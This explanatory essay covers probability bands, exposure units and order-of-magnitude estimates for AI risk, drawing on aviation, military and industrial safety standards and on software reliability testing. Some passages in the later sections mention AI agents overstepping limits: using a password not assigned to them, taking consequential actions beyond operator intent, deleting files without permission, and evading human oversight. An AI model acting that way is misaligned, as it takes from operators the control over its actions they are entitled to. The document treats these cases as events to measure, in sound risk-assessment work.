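# Risk Bands and Order-of-Magnitude Estimates for AI Risk

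## What a risk band is and why AI assessors use one

A risk band is a range of probabilities with stated numerical limits that an assessor treats as one category. Most bands are a factor of ten wide. For example, one might run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Aviation regulators have long sorted failures into such categories. AI assessors have begun to do the same, largely because they have to estimate the probability of harms that have no track record.

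A hypothetical company is about to release an AI model and wants to know how likely it is that someone will use the model in a cyberattack costing $100 million. Three assessors with the same opinion could express it differently. One might write that the risk is "low", another "3.7% a year", and the third "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 a year".

Readers can do very little with a risk rating of "low". The rating is consistent with the attack happening, because low risks sometimes occur, and with twenty years passing without an attack. Readers also can't compare it with a "low" from a rival company's assessor, which could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher has no definite estimate to argue against.

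"3.7% a year" is much more useful, because the reader can compare it with a limit of, say, 1% and see that it is over. But for a new AI system, the assessor probably can't explain why the figure is 3.7% and not 3.2% or 5%. Stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows is false precision. It does some harm if a manager then ranks this model as riskier than one rated 3.5%, when nobody could tell the two apart.

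The band doesn't show whether the assessor had 1.5% or 9% in mind, but a reader can still compare it with a limit of 1 in 1,000 and, given enough years of use, check it against what happened. Suppose ten comparable models each stay in use for ten years, which makes 100 system-years. The band implies between one and ten such attacks on average, so thirty would show that the assessor had set it too low. No attacks would prove little, because even at 1 in 100 a year there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 system-years. But 500 system-years without an attack would be strong evidence that the true figure lies below the band.

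Loose wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades AI companies' published safety policies, gave one developer 10% for expressing the risk it would tolerate as scenarios with probabilities attached, and 0% for expressing it as severity times probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice of format open. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code offers as examples the single word "moderate", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range alongside a range of damage in euros.

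### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability has at least two meanings, and AI assessors need both. The older habit in engineering is to treat it as a frequency, the share of trials in which an event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes two well-known problems with this. First, some events happen only once, such as a particular presidential election, and a single trial can only give a frequency of 0 or 1. Second, the frequency depends on which group is counted. A man's chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the frequencies alone don't show which group is right. Assessors face the same problem with a newly released AI model, which they could group with the developer's earlier models, with all chatbots, or with hacking tools.

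Probability can also be a degree of belief, which is standardly defined by betting. A person believes an event to degree 3% if 3 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens. This definition works for one-off events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone with an imprecise opinion may find a range of prices acceptable. An assessor who finds any price between 1 cent and 10 cents acceptable in effect holds a belief that covers a band, from 1% to 10%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that people who evaluate models give ranges. An evaluator might report a 25% to 50% chance that a model produces inaccurate information, instead of a 40% chance, and readers should take the range as what the evaluator believes on present knowledge. Comparing it with the chances of coin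 tosses and dice rolls helps to clarify what it means.

People mix up the two senses when they describe test results. If a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 1,000 test prompts, 0.3% is a frequency on that test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues against calling such figures probabilities of unsafe behaviour and favours "observed frequency". One reason is that many tests weight every category of harm equally, while some requests from real users are orders of magnitude more common than others.

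The gap is widest for events that nobody has yet seen. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a frequentist may put the probability of an unobserved harm at zero, while a Bayesian starts with a prior (an estimate made before seeing the data) and so arrives at a probability above zero. They worry that a company that treats "never observed" as "zero" has an incentive to collect less data.

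### Orders of magnitude and logarithmic scales

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 are two orders of magnitude apart. On a one-metre ruler that runs from impossible to certain, 1 in 10 is ten centimetres from the impossible end and 1 in 1,000 is one millimetre from it. At a hundredth of a millimetre, 1 in 100,000 is indistinguishable from zero by eye. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length, so rare events get as much room as common ones. It has no zero, because any probability on it can be divided by ten again.

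On this scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, lower than the ordinary average of 5.5%. Equal steps on the scale multiply the risk by equal factors, so multiplying 1% by the square root of ten (about 3.16) gives the midpoint, and multiplying by it again gives 10%.

That number explains a remark in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" destroys humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years at about 1 in 10. He asked readers to take this as the right order of magnitude and said it could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. A reader commenting on the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explained the factor of 3 by noting that someone who rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can be off by at most the square root of ten before another power is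 nearer. On this reading, Ord's "1 in 10" covers roughly 3% to 32%. That range only partly overlaps the band in the cyberattack example, which has 1 in 10 at its upper edge rather than in the middle.

### Exposure, severity and expected harm

The figure of 3.7% is incomplete without an exposure unit, which is what the probability is counted per. Changing the unit can change the figure by orders of magnitude. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm, which is usually small, with the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year, which grows with the number of users and over time. Suppose a model answers 100 million queries a day, or 36.5 billion a year. If each query independently had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to the $100 million attack, the chance for the year would be about 3.6%. The same risk can therefore be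 reported as "one in a trillion" or "nearly 4%", and a company that wanted to look safe would have reason to choose the first. A longer period also raises the probability. At 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 31%, which lies in a different band from the yearly figure.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Severity is how much harm results if the event happens, measured in deaths, money or some other stated unit. Money is the usual choice because it makes different kinds of harm comparable, but some harms are hard to express in money. An EU court has awarded one person €400 over an unlawful transfer of personal data, but when the European Commission assessed the AI Act's likely impact, it concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

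The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to calculate expected harm by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding up the results. In an example from Gasiola and colleagues, a 30% chance of losing 1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 300. In the cyberattack case, 3.7% of $100 million is $3.7 million a year, and the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 gives between $1 million and $10 million.

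Expected harm alone doesn't show how severe an event would be. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster comes to only $100,000 a year, far less than the cyberattack, yet many people would refuse to call it the smaller problem. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first, since it bans some uses of AI however improbable the harm. Assessors need to state probability and severity separately, because reporting only their product would hide the severity, which matters most in such cases.

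### Bands, Fermi estimates and anchored words

Bands often appear alongside two other practices, and writers tend to lump all three together as rough estimates. The first is the Fermi estimate, in which an assessor splits a quantity into factors, guesses each one and multiplies them. For the cyberattack, the assessor might guess that 500 criminal groups have the skill to try, that each has a 10% chance of using this model for a major attack in a given year, and that such an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 million of damage. The product is 0.05 attacks of that size a year, or about a 5% chance of one in a given year.

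A band is a way of reporting a number, whatever its source. The assessor could report that 5% as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but could also have reached the same band from incident records or a vote among experts. A verbal category is a label, such as "unlikely". It becomes an anchored category when someone attaches a range to it, for instance by stating that "unlikely" in this document means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 a year.

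Each can go wrong without the others. The Fermi estimate above could be off by a factor of thirty if the guess about criminal groups is poor, and a band one factor of ten wide is too narrow to absorb that error. An assessor can also give a sound band a misleading label. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and they keep the steps separate. They list Fermi estimates as one form of expert judgement that assessors may use, and ask for the result on a scale of likelihood levels that mostly fall by factors of ten.

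This kind of assessment is called semi-quantitative, but the term can mislead. *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, defines semi-quantitative assessment as using bins or scores "whose values and meanings are not maintained in other contexts". That definition fits a score of 4 out of 5, but not a band with stated limits and a stated exposure unit, because 1 in 100 a year is the same quantity in a hospital as in an AI laboratory.

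### The case for bands and the main worry about them

The argument for risk bands is that people assessing a new AI system can often distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 1,000, but not 3% from 4%. Wisakanto and colleagues defend coarse bands on the ground that an exact probability for an unprecedented event suggests knowledge that nobody has.

Assessors need far less evidence to tell apart risks that differ by orders of magnitude than risks that are close together, though they may not have even that much. If they had only incident counts, they would need records covering roughly 2,500 system-years to separate a yearly rate of 3% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards. They would need only about 40 system-years to separate 1 in 10 from 1 in 1,000, because at a yearly rate of 1 in 10 the chance of 40 system-years without an incident is only 1.5%. In a post on Ord's estimates,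 MichaelA called uncertainty of a factor of 3 "remarkably un-uncertain" for existential risks and suspected that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might remain after a decade of research. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a harder problem, which is that nobody has yet imagined some of the harms from the most advanced AI. Assessors cannot assign a band of any width to a harm they have not identified.

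Another advantage of bands over bare words is that evidence can show a band is wrong, as thirty attacks in 100 system-years would. This holds for harms that recur. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the commenter who explained the factor of 3 doubted that calling a single probability accurate means anything. One can test whether a forecaster's probabilities match outcomes over many events, and then hope that the skill carries over to such a catastrophe.

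The remaining argument is that giving a range is honest because the assessor claims no more than they know. This argument is strongest when the assessor picks the limits to fit the evidence, as with "between 25% and 50%". Ready-made bands fit the evidence less closely because the scale's designer chose their width in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this simplification and welcome it because it spares assessors the "grueling" work of setting an uncertainty figure for every estimate.

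However, a wide range can let people who disagree appear to agree. Suppose one assessor privately puts the yearly chance of the cyberattack at 1.1% and a colleague puts it at 9%. Both sign a report that puts the risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The expected harm is $1.1 million a year by the first estimate and $9 million by the second, so a safeguard that costs $4 million a year and reliably prevents the attack is worth its price only if the second estimate is right. The assessors may also not discover that they disagree. In Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure, a large divergence between estimates prompts assessors to compare their assumptions, but two assessors who choose the same band show no divergence.

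A defender of bands can answer that neither assessor could have justified their own figure, 1.1% or 9%, over the other's, so the report has hidden only noise. That depends on how finely assessors can distinguish risks. The case for bands assumes that they can distinguish risks that differ by a factor of 100 but not risks that differ by a factor of 1.3. The estimates in the example differ by a factor of about eight, which lies between those two cases.

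## Probability categories in aviation and military safety standards

Engineers have sorted failures into probability bands since the 1960s but still don't agree on how wide a band should be. Civil aviation uses bands that span a factor of 100, while the main standard for industrial safety systems uses bands that span a factor of ten. Most of the US military's bands also span a factor of ten, but one spans a factor of 1,000. These fields agree more closely on the evidence an engineer needs before placing a system in a band, and AI developers mostly lack that evidence.

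### The US military standard

American forces and their contractors assess hazards in weapons, vehicles and other equipment using MIL-STD-882E, first issued as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, an amended version from September 2023, as current. In a conference talk, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link Change 1 to a plan for reducing harm to civilians. They add that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and had not yet recommended whether to revise or replace it.

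The table gives the probability levels from the 2012 text.

| Level | For one item | Across the fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often in its life | Occurs continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times in its life | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur at some time in its life | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
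| Remote (D) | Unlikely in its life, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it won't occur | Unlikely, but possible | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

The last level, F, is for hazards that designers have eliminated. Training, warnings and protective equipment can make a mishap less likely, but the Department of Defense does not accept them as grounds for assigning level F.

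The numbers have been optional since the 2012 revision, which moved them from the mandatory section to an appendix as an example (Rodriguez, 2012, *MIL-STD-882E*). Smith (2012), in a talk at the same conference, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, says this was because a study for the Pentagon had concluded that compulsory numbers could lead to wrong conclusions and a "false sense of certainty". The standard still generally prefers representative failure data to verbal judgement where such data exist.

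The words and the numbers also contradict each other if both refer to the life of one item. A mishap that "will occur several times" in an item's life can't have a probability of at most 1 in 10 over that life. They are consistent if the probability is per use and the item is used about 1,000 times, in which case "probable" means 10 to 100 occurrences in a lifetime and "occasional" means one to ten. The appendix allows this reading because it lets assessors count per item life, missile firing, flight hour, mile or year. The table's numbers don't specify a probability until the assessor chooses an exposure unit.

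"Remote" covers three orders of magnitude, as many as the three levels above it combined if "frequent" is capped at a probability of 1. No one derived this width from evidence. McAllister and Turner recall in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that the committee that set the numbers had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'".

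The choice of event can also move a hazard between bands. Smith counts 751 rollovers of armoured trucks since November 2007. About 20,000 of these trucks were in the war zone in September 2012. Smith rates the hazard "occasional" because rollovers will happen several times across a fleet, but 751 rollovers among 20,000 trucks is a rate of roughly 3.8% per truck, which is in the numerical range for "probable". Counting only the 21 rollovers that killed Americans gives about 1 per 1,000 trucks, which is at the very bottom of the range for "occasional".

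### Civil aviation

Aviation regulators set the exposure unit, normally the flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) is the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Its terms match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

The guidance matches each probability band to the most severe failure allowed in it. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, and a major one reduces them significantly. A hazardous failure may kill or seriously injure a few people, while a catastrophic one kills two or more, usually with the loss of the airplane. The last column of the table applies the bands to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours.

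| Category | Probability per flight hour | Meaning in words | Worst failure allowed | Occurrences in the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | At least once in each airplane's life | Minor | 600 to 60,000 |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Several times across a number of airplanes | Major | 6 to 600 |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | A few times across all airplanes of the type | Hazardous | 0.06 to 6 |
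| Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less | Never, across all airplanes of the type | Catastrophic | 0.06 or fewer |

In a fleet of this size, the verbal descriptions and numerical limits agree well. The limits are deliberately approximate because data on component failures are rarely precise. The FAA attaches the phrase "on the order of" to every limit, and for the two rarest categories it accepts a result up to three times the limit. A calculated probability of 3 in a billion can therefore qualify as extremely improbable.

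For failures that matter only during one part of a flight, such as the landing, the FAA has manufacturers calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. Dividing by the full duration would make the same landing failure look ten times rarer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight.

The military and civil scales both use the word "remote", but for very different risks. A failure with a probability of 1 in a billion per flight hour, at the edge of "extremely improbable" in civil aviation, has a 6-in-100,000 chance of happening during an airplane's life of 60,000 flight hours. On the military scale, which measures probability over the life of an item, that chance is classified as "remote".

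### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems, such as automatic shutdown systems in refineries, that protect people from machinery and industrial processes. Its bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), describe how often the protection fails dangerously, not how often accidents happen.

| Level | Used rarely: dangerous failures per demand | Used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
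|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to protection that has to act no more than once a year. If pressure in a tank reaches a dangerous level once a decade and the shutdown system is SIL 2, the system will fail to stop an overpressure once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. An engineer who reported the system's failure probability as the annual risk of an explosion would overstate that risk by a factor of ten.

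AI safeguards also have both a failure probability per demand and a failure rate per year. A filter that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests would let through about 50 a year if it received 50,000 harmful requests in that time.

The hourly rates in the table can also be converted to yearly rates by multiplying by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A continuous system at SIL 1 has a dangerous failure rate of about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 a year, the same as the band for the $100 million cyberattack in the previous section. Industrial engineers would therefore place that band at the weakest of their four levels.

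### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is a budget that regulators divided up. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators started from the accident record:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from faults in the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to weather, crew error and other causes. That left an allowance of 1 per 10 million flight hours for all system faults together.
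3. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check it against this total proved impractical. The regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 1 per billion flight hours.

All three inputs are powers of ten, and the third is an assumption about a number nobody had counted. If an airplane had 1,000 such conditions and each were exactly at the limit, system faults alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate originally estimated for all causes combined. If most conditions were far below the limit, the total could be acceptable even with 1,000 conditions.

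The FAA says the values are not its targets for accident rates. It has kept them unchanged because airplanes designed under the whole method, which includes much more than the numbers, have proved acceptably safe in service. This service record supports the values better than their derivation does, but it covers only conventional airliners. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. Those aircraft have no comparable service record, and the assumption of 100 failure conditions came from large airplanes.

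An AI regulator who wanted to repeat the derivation would have no settled rate of severe accidents, per million hours or per billion queries, to start from. The regulator could choose a tolerable rate instead, but would still need to know roughly how many ways a model could cause a catastrophe before dividing that rate among them.

### How engineers support a claim

Engineers cannot observe an airplane for a billion hours before certifying it, so they measure the failure rates of its parts, which are much higher, and calculate how often the parts would fail in a dangerous combination.

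Smith gives the example of a single component that fails once every 100,000 hours on average and is used for 2,000 hours. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−2,000/100,000), or about 2%, which is "probable" (level B) on the military scale. Smith's slide gives the right letter but the wrong word, calling it "Remote (B)". A reader can catch the mistake because the slide also includes the 2% figure.

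For a whole system, engineers draw a fault tree, starting with the unwanted event at the top and working down through the failures that could cause it. If two failures must both happen, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either is enough, they add them, which is a close approximation when the probabilities are small.

The FAA works through a tree with seven combinations of failures that would each cause a catastrophe on a flight of 2.5 hours. One combination pairs a part that fails in flight with a backup that may already have failed without anyone noticing:

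- The active part fails at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, so its probability of failing during the flight is 2.5 in 10 million.
- The hidden part fails at a rate of 4 in 1 million per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed by the end of that interval is about 4 in 1,000.
- Multiplied together, these give 1 in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per flight hour.

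Redundancy makes such a low figure possible. Neither part is extraordinarily reliable, and engineers could confirm both failure rates from service records or long tests. The seven combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is inside the "extremely improbable" band.

Yet the FAA marks three of the seven as unacceptable. The combination above breaks a separate rule that a hidden failure may be present with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The other two break a limit on how likely a catastrophe becomes once a hidden failure has occurred. These rules prevent a manufacturer from offsetting one poor safeguard with a very low failure probability elsewhere in the calculation.

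Smith's published example is the unintended firing of a gun. The fault tree gives a probability of 1.08 in 10,000, which falls in the military's "remote" band. Smith warns that the result depends on the tree's logic and the probabilities of the contributing events, either of which may be wrong.

Smith also assigns "remote" to a much less likely failure. A simulation produced 125 failures in 500,000 runs, or 2.5 in 10,000. Separately, 577 real trials produced no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 5.2 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Smith multiplies the two figures to get 1.3 in a million. The gun's figure is about 80 times higher, but a reader who saw only the two labels would think the risks were alike.

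Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent. Suppose that in the FAA's combination, 1% of the faults that disable the active part also disable the backup, perhaps because both draw on the same power supply. The probability of losing both then rises from 1 in a billion per flight to about 3.5 in a billion, and most of that total comes from the shared faults.

For this reason, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. Engineers look for shared causes such as fire, leaking fluid, power loss and maintenance mistakes, and they check whether equipment installed close together could fail together. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, a set of changes to the European rules, contains the same ban on single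 failures. In its guidance on aircraft vibration, EASA says that regulators don't normally accept the loss of two hydraulic systems as extremely improbable, whatever the calculated probability.

### Why software gets no failure probability

Hardware wears out or breaks at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails when a situation arises that its design handles wrongly, and it will fail in the same way every time that situation recurs. Installing a second copy as a backup doesn't help, because both copies contain the same mistake.

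The Department of Defense's safety standard says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Assessors instead consider how severe a mishap the software could contribute to and how much control the software has. The control scale runs from software with no effect on safety to "autonomous" software, which controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of a planned intervention in time to prevent a mishap. Severity and control together determine the "level of rigour", which is how thoroughly developers must check the software.

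Autonomous software that could cause a death falls under the strictest level, which requires developers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety tests. Software that only informs an operator's decisions, with little at stake, needs just the safety tests. If a team skips tasks from the strictest level, it must record the software's contribution to risk as "high", and a manager has to decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

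In civil aviation, the FAA also accepts a disciplined development process in place of exhaustive testing for complex systems, with rigour that depends on how severe a malfunction would be. It explains that exhaustive testing is either impossible, because nobody can list all of a system's states, or impractical, because there are too many. For airborne software it refers to DO-178, an industry standard with five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. IEC 61508 combines failure rates for random hardware faults with recommended development techniques for mistakes in software.

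Rigorous development is evidence of care, but its relation to the actual failure rate is uncertain. A developer who completes every task for level A has not shown that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept this because they know of no way to measure such a low rate before the software enters service.

### What testing can show

Two papers from 1993 explain why there was no known way to verify that software is extremely reliable. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

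If software fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below r need about 3/r hours without a failure, because software failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of running that long.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running day and night |
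|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

One failure during the test increases the required test time. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new program and strictly must start the test again. Even normal service takes too long to confirm the lowest rate. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate three billion hours.

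Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. The first was to use statistical models that predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they found that these models also need far too much testing at such low failure rates. The second was to have separate teams write different versions of the program, so that the majority can outvote a faulty version. The claimed benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that at very low failure rates would take just as much testing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had also reported in 1986 that 27 versions, written separately from one specification and run on a million test cases, failed together more often than independence would predict.

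Littlewood and Strigini express the limit in terms of belief. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t hours of operation without a failure, a standard way of representing that initial ignorance gives the software a probability of t/(t + s) of running another s hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99% chance of running the next ten hours without failure and a 50% chance of running the next 1,000. The assessor would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to justify even odds of a billion more.

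An assessor can reach a lower estimated failure rate by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, but then most of the claimed reliability comes from that belief rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual grounds for such a belief, including good development practice and experience with similar programs, and did not find them strong enough to support failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour.

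Some programs may really be that reliable, but these arguments limit what anyone can know about this beforehand. The arguments are much weaker for higher failure rates. A developer can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour in under two weeks with 1,000 copies, provided the test conditions match real use and the testers notice every failure.

### How far AI systems meet the conditions

The volume of use gives AI developers one large advantage over aircraft manufacturers. The model in the previous section answered 100 million queries a day, so it would take 30 days to collect three billion. If a given failure never occurred in those queries, that would be enough to show that it happens less than once in a billion queries. Because the model answers so many queries, the failure might still occur as often as every ten days. For the $100 million cyberattack, with its assumed chance of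 one in a trillion per query, the same test would take about 82 years.

A model would have to stay unchanged for those 82 years. Developers usually freeze the learned weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) when they release a version, but they change the instructions, tools and filters around it, and they replace the model itself long before that period ends. The FAA expects a manufacturer that modifies an airplane to assess at least whether the old safety analysis still holds. An AI developer could apply the same rule to its logs and count failures from before an update only if the update could not have affected them.

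Independence is harder to find in AI systems. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy misbehave will probably work on the others. Separate safeguards may also share weaknesses. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 1 in a million harmful requests. But if the filter misses half of the harmful answers the model gives, for instance because users asked for coded replies, the figure is 1 in 2,000. Under the FAA's rule, the two safeguards would count as one until the developer showed that they fail independently.

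Aviation's bands also leave out deliberate attacks, the most important cause in the cyberattack example. The FAA excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the outside events its analysis covers, and it considers the probability of flight crew errors impossible to quantify at present. Unlike bad weather, an attacker looks for weak points and, after finding one in a model, can use it thousands of times and share it. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to failures under attack, and the rate can rise sharply overnight without any change to the model.

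AI developers also cannot fully rely on the method that engineers use for ordinary software. They can document requirements, review the surrounding code and run demanding safety tests, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned weights, which reviewers cannot check line by line against a requirement. The strictest military level includes an analysis of the code, and there is no close equivalent for the model itself.

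Of these conditions, operating history is the one developers could do most to supply. They can use deployment logs to estimate the frequency of failures that are common enough to count and visible in the logs, such as an AI agent deleting files without permission. If reviewers checked a random sample of 100,000 agent tasks and found 30 such deletions, the estimated rate would be 3 in 10,000 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 4.3 in 10,000. The whole interval lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the developer could report that band with tasks as the exposure unit and the sample as evidence.

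Service data can greatly change an accepted figure. For the chance that a flight will need its stall warning, the FAA lists an older value of 1 in 100 and a value 2,500 times lower, 4 in 1 million, from a 2017 Dutch report. Where a new system lacks adequate data, the FAA advises manufacturers to build in extra caution and lets them relax it later using service records. An AI developer could likewise start with a pessimistic band and move to a lower one only as logs accumulate.

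Logs can supply only part of the fault tree for a cyberattack. They can show how often users ask for help with attack tools and, after an audit, how often the safeguards miss such requests. They usually won't show whether a user then broke into a company, or whether the attack would have failed without the model. Investigators might learn this from victims and the police, but only for attacks that somebody discovers and traces.

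For some outside conditions, such as icing worse than an airplane's certified limit, the FAA has no accepted data, so a manufacturer must justify any probability below 1 that it uses. The same rule would be severe for AI. The Fermi estimate in the previous section relied on a guess that 1 in 1,000 major attacks does $100 million of damage. If the assessor could not justify that fraction and used 1 instead, the estimate would rise from 0.05 such attacks a year to 50. Few people would believe that figure, so the assessor has to estimate the fraction by judgement.

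## Designing a likelihood scale for AI risks

A likelihood scale is a set of risk bands with rules for using them. Its designer has to define the event, choose an exposure unit and a period, and state which safeguards to assume before deciding where the bands begin and end. Mistakes in these early choices can matter more than mistakes in setting the bands. On a factor-of-ten scale, changing the exposure unit can move the same failure by six bands, or a factor of a million, while misjudging where a risk lies within a band produces an error of at most a factor of ten.

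### Defining the event

People can check a probability only if they can agree on whether the event happened. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as a risk in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". That wording is clear enough for a press release but too vague for a likelihood scale. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) uses a password it found in a shared folder, and an employee notices the next day. One investigator could call this evasion because nobody approved it, while another could disagree because the agent's logs recorded everything and somebody read them. A better definition is "the agent used a password that its operator had not assigned to it", because anyone with the logs can check it.

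Real incidents raise the same difficulty. Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), reported several cases over the summer in which agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. Investigators may struggle to establish afterwards what an operator intended, so a better test is whether the agent exceeded its written permissions. Assessors also need to define how large an effect must be to count as "consequential", and the UK has no official threshold they can use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

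The UK government uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" to set the size of each national emergency it assesses. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask for a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk so that they don't compare the best case of one with the worst case of another. The likelihood estimate applies only to that scenario. For example, a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill is less likely than a pandemic of any size.

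Two teams could still disagree about what is plausible, and each detail they add to a scenario makes it less likely. An AI assessor can avoid both problems by setting a numerical minimum, such as "at least $1 million in losses", which covers every outcome at least that bad.

### Choosing the exposure unit and period

If a model fails once in every 10 million queries and answers 100 million independent queries a day, it will fail about ten times a day. The table shows the same failure rate in four exposure units.

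| Exposure unit | Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| One user for a year, at ten queries a day | 3,650 | 0.00037 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| All users for an hour | 4.2 million | 0.42 | 34% |
| All users for a day | 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

All four rows are correct, and each is useful to somebody. A customer would want the yearly figure for one user, while the team that handles incidents would want the daily figure for all users.

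Probability stops being informative in the last row, because ten failures a day and 10,000 failures a day both give a probability of almost 100%. For failures this common, assessors should report the expected number.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is often wrong for AI. If users copy a harmful prompt from one another, failures might come in bursts of 1,000. An average of ten failures a day would then mean one burst about every 100 days, and the chance of a failure on any given day would be about 1%. The assessor would need to report both how often bursts occur and how large they are.

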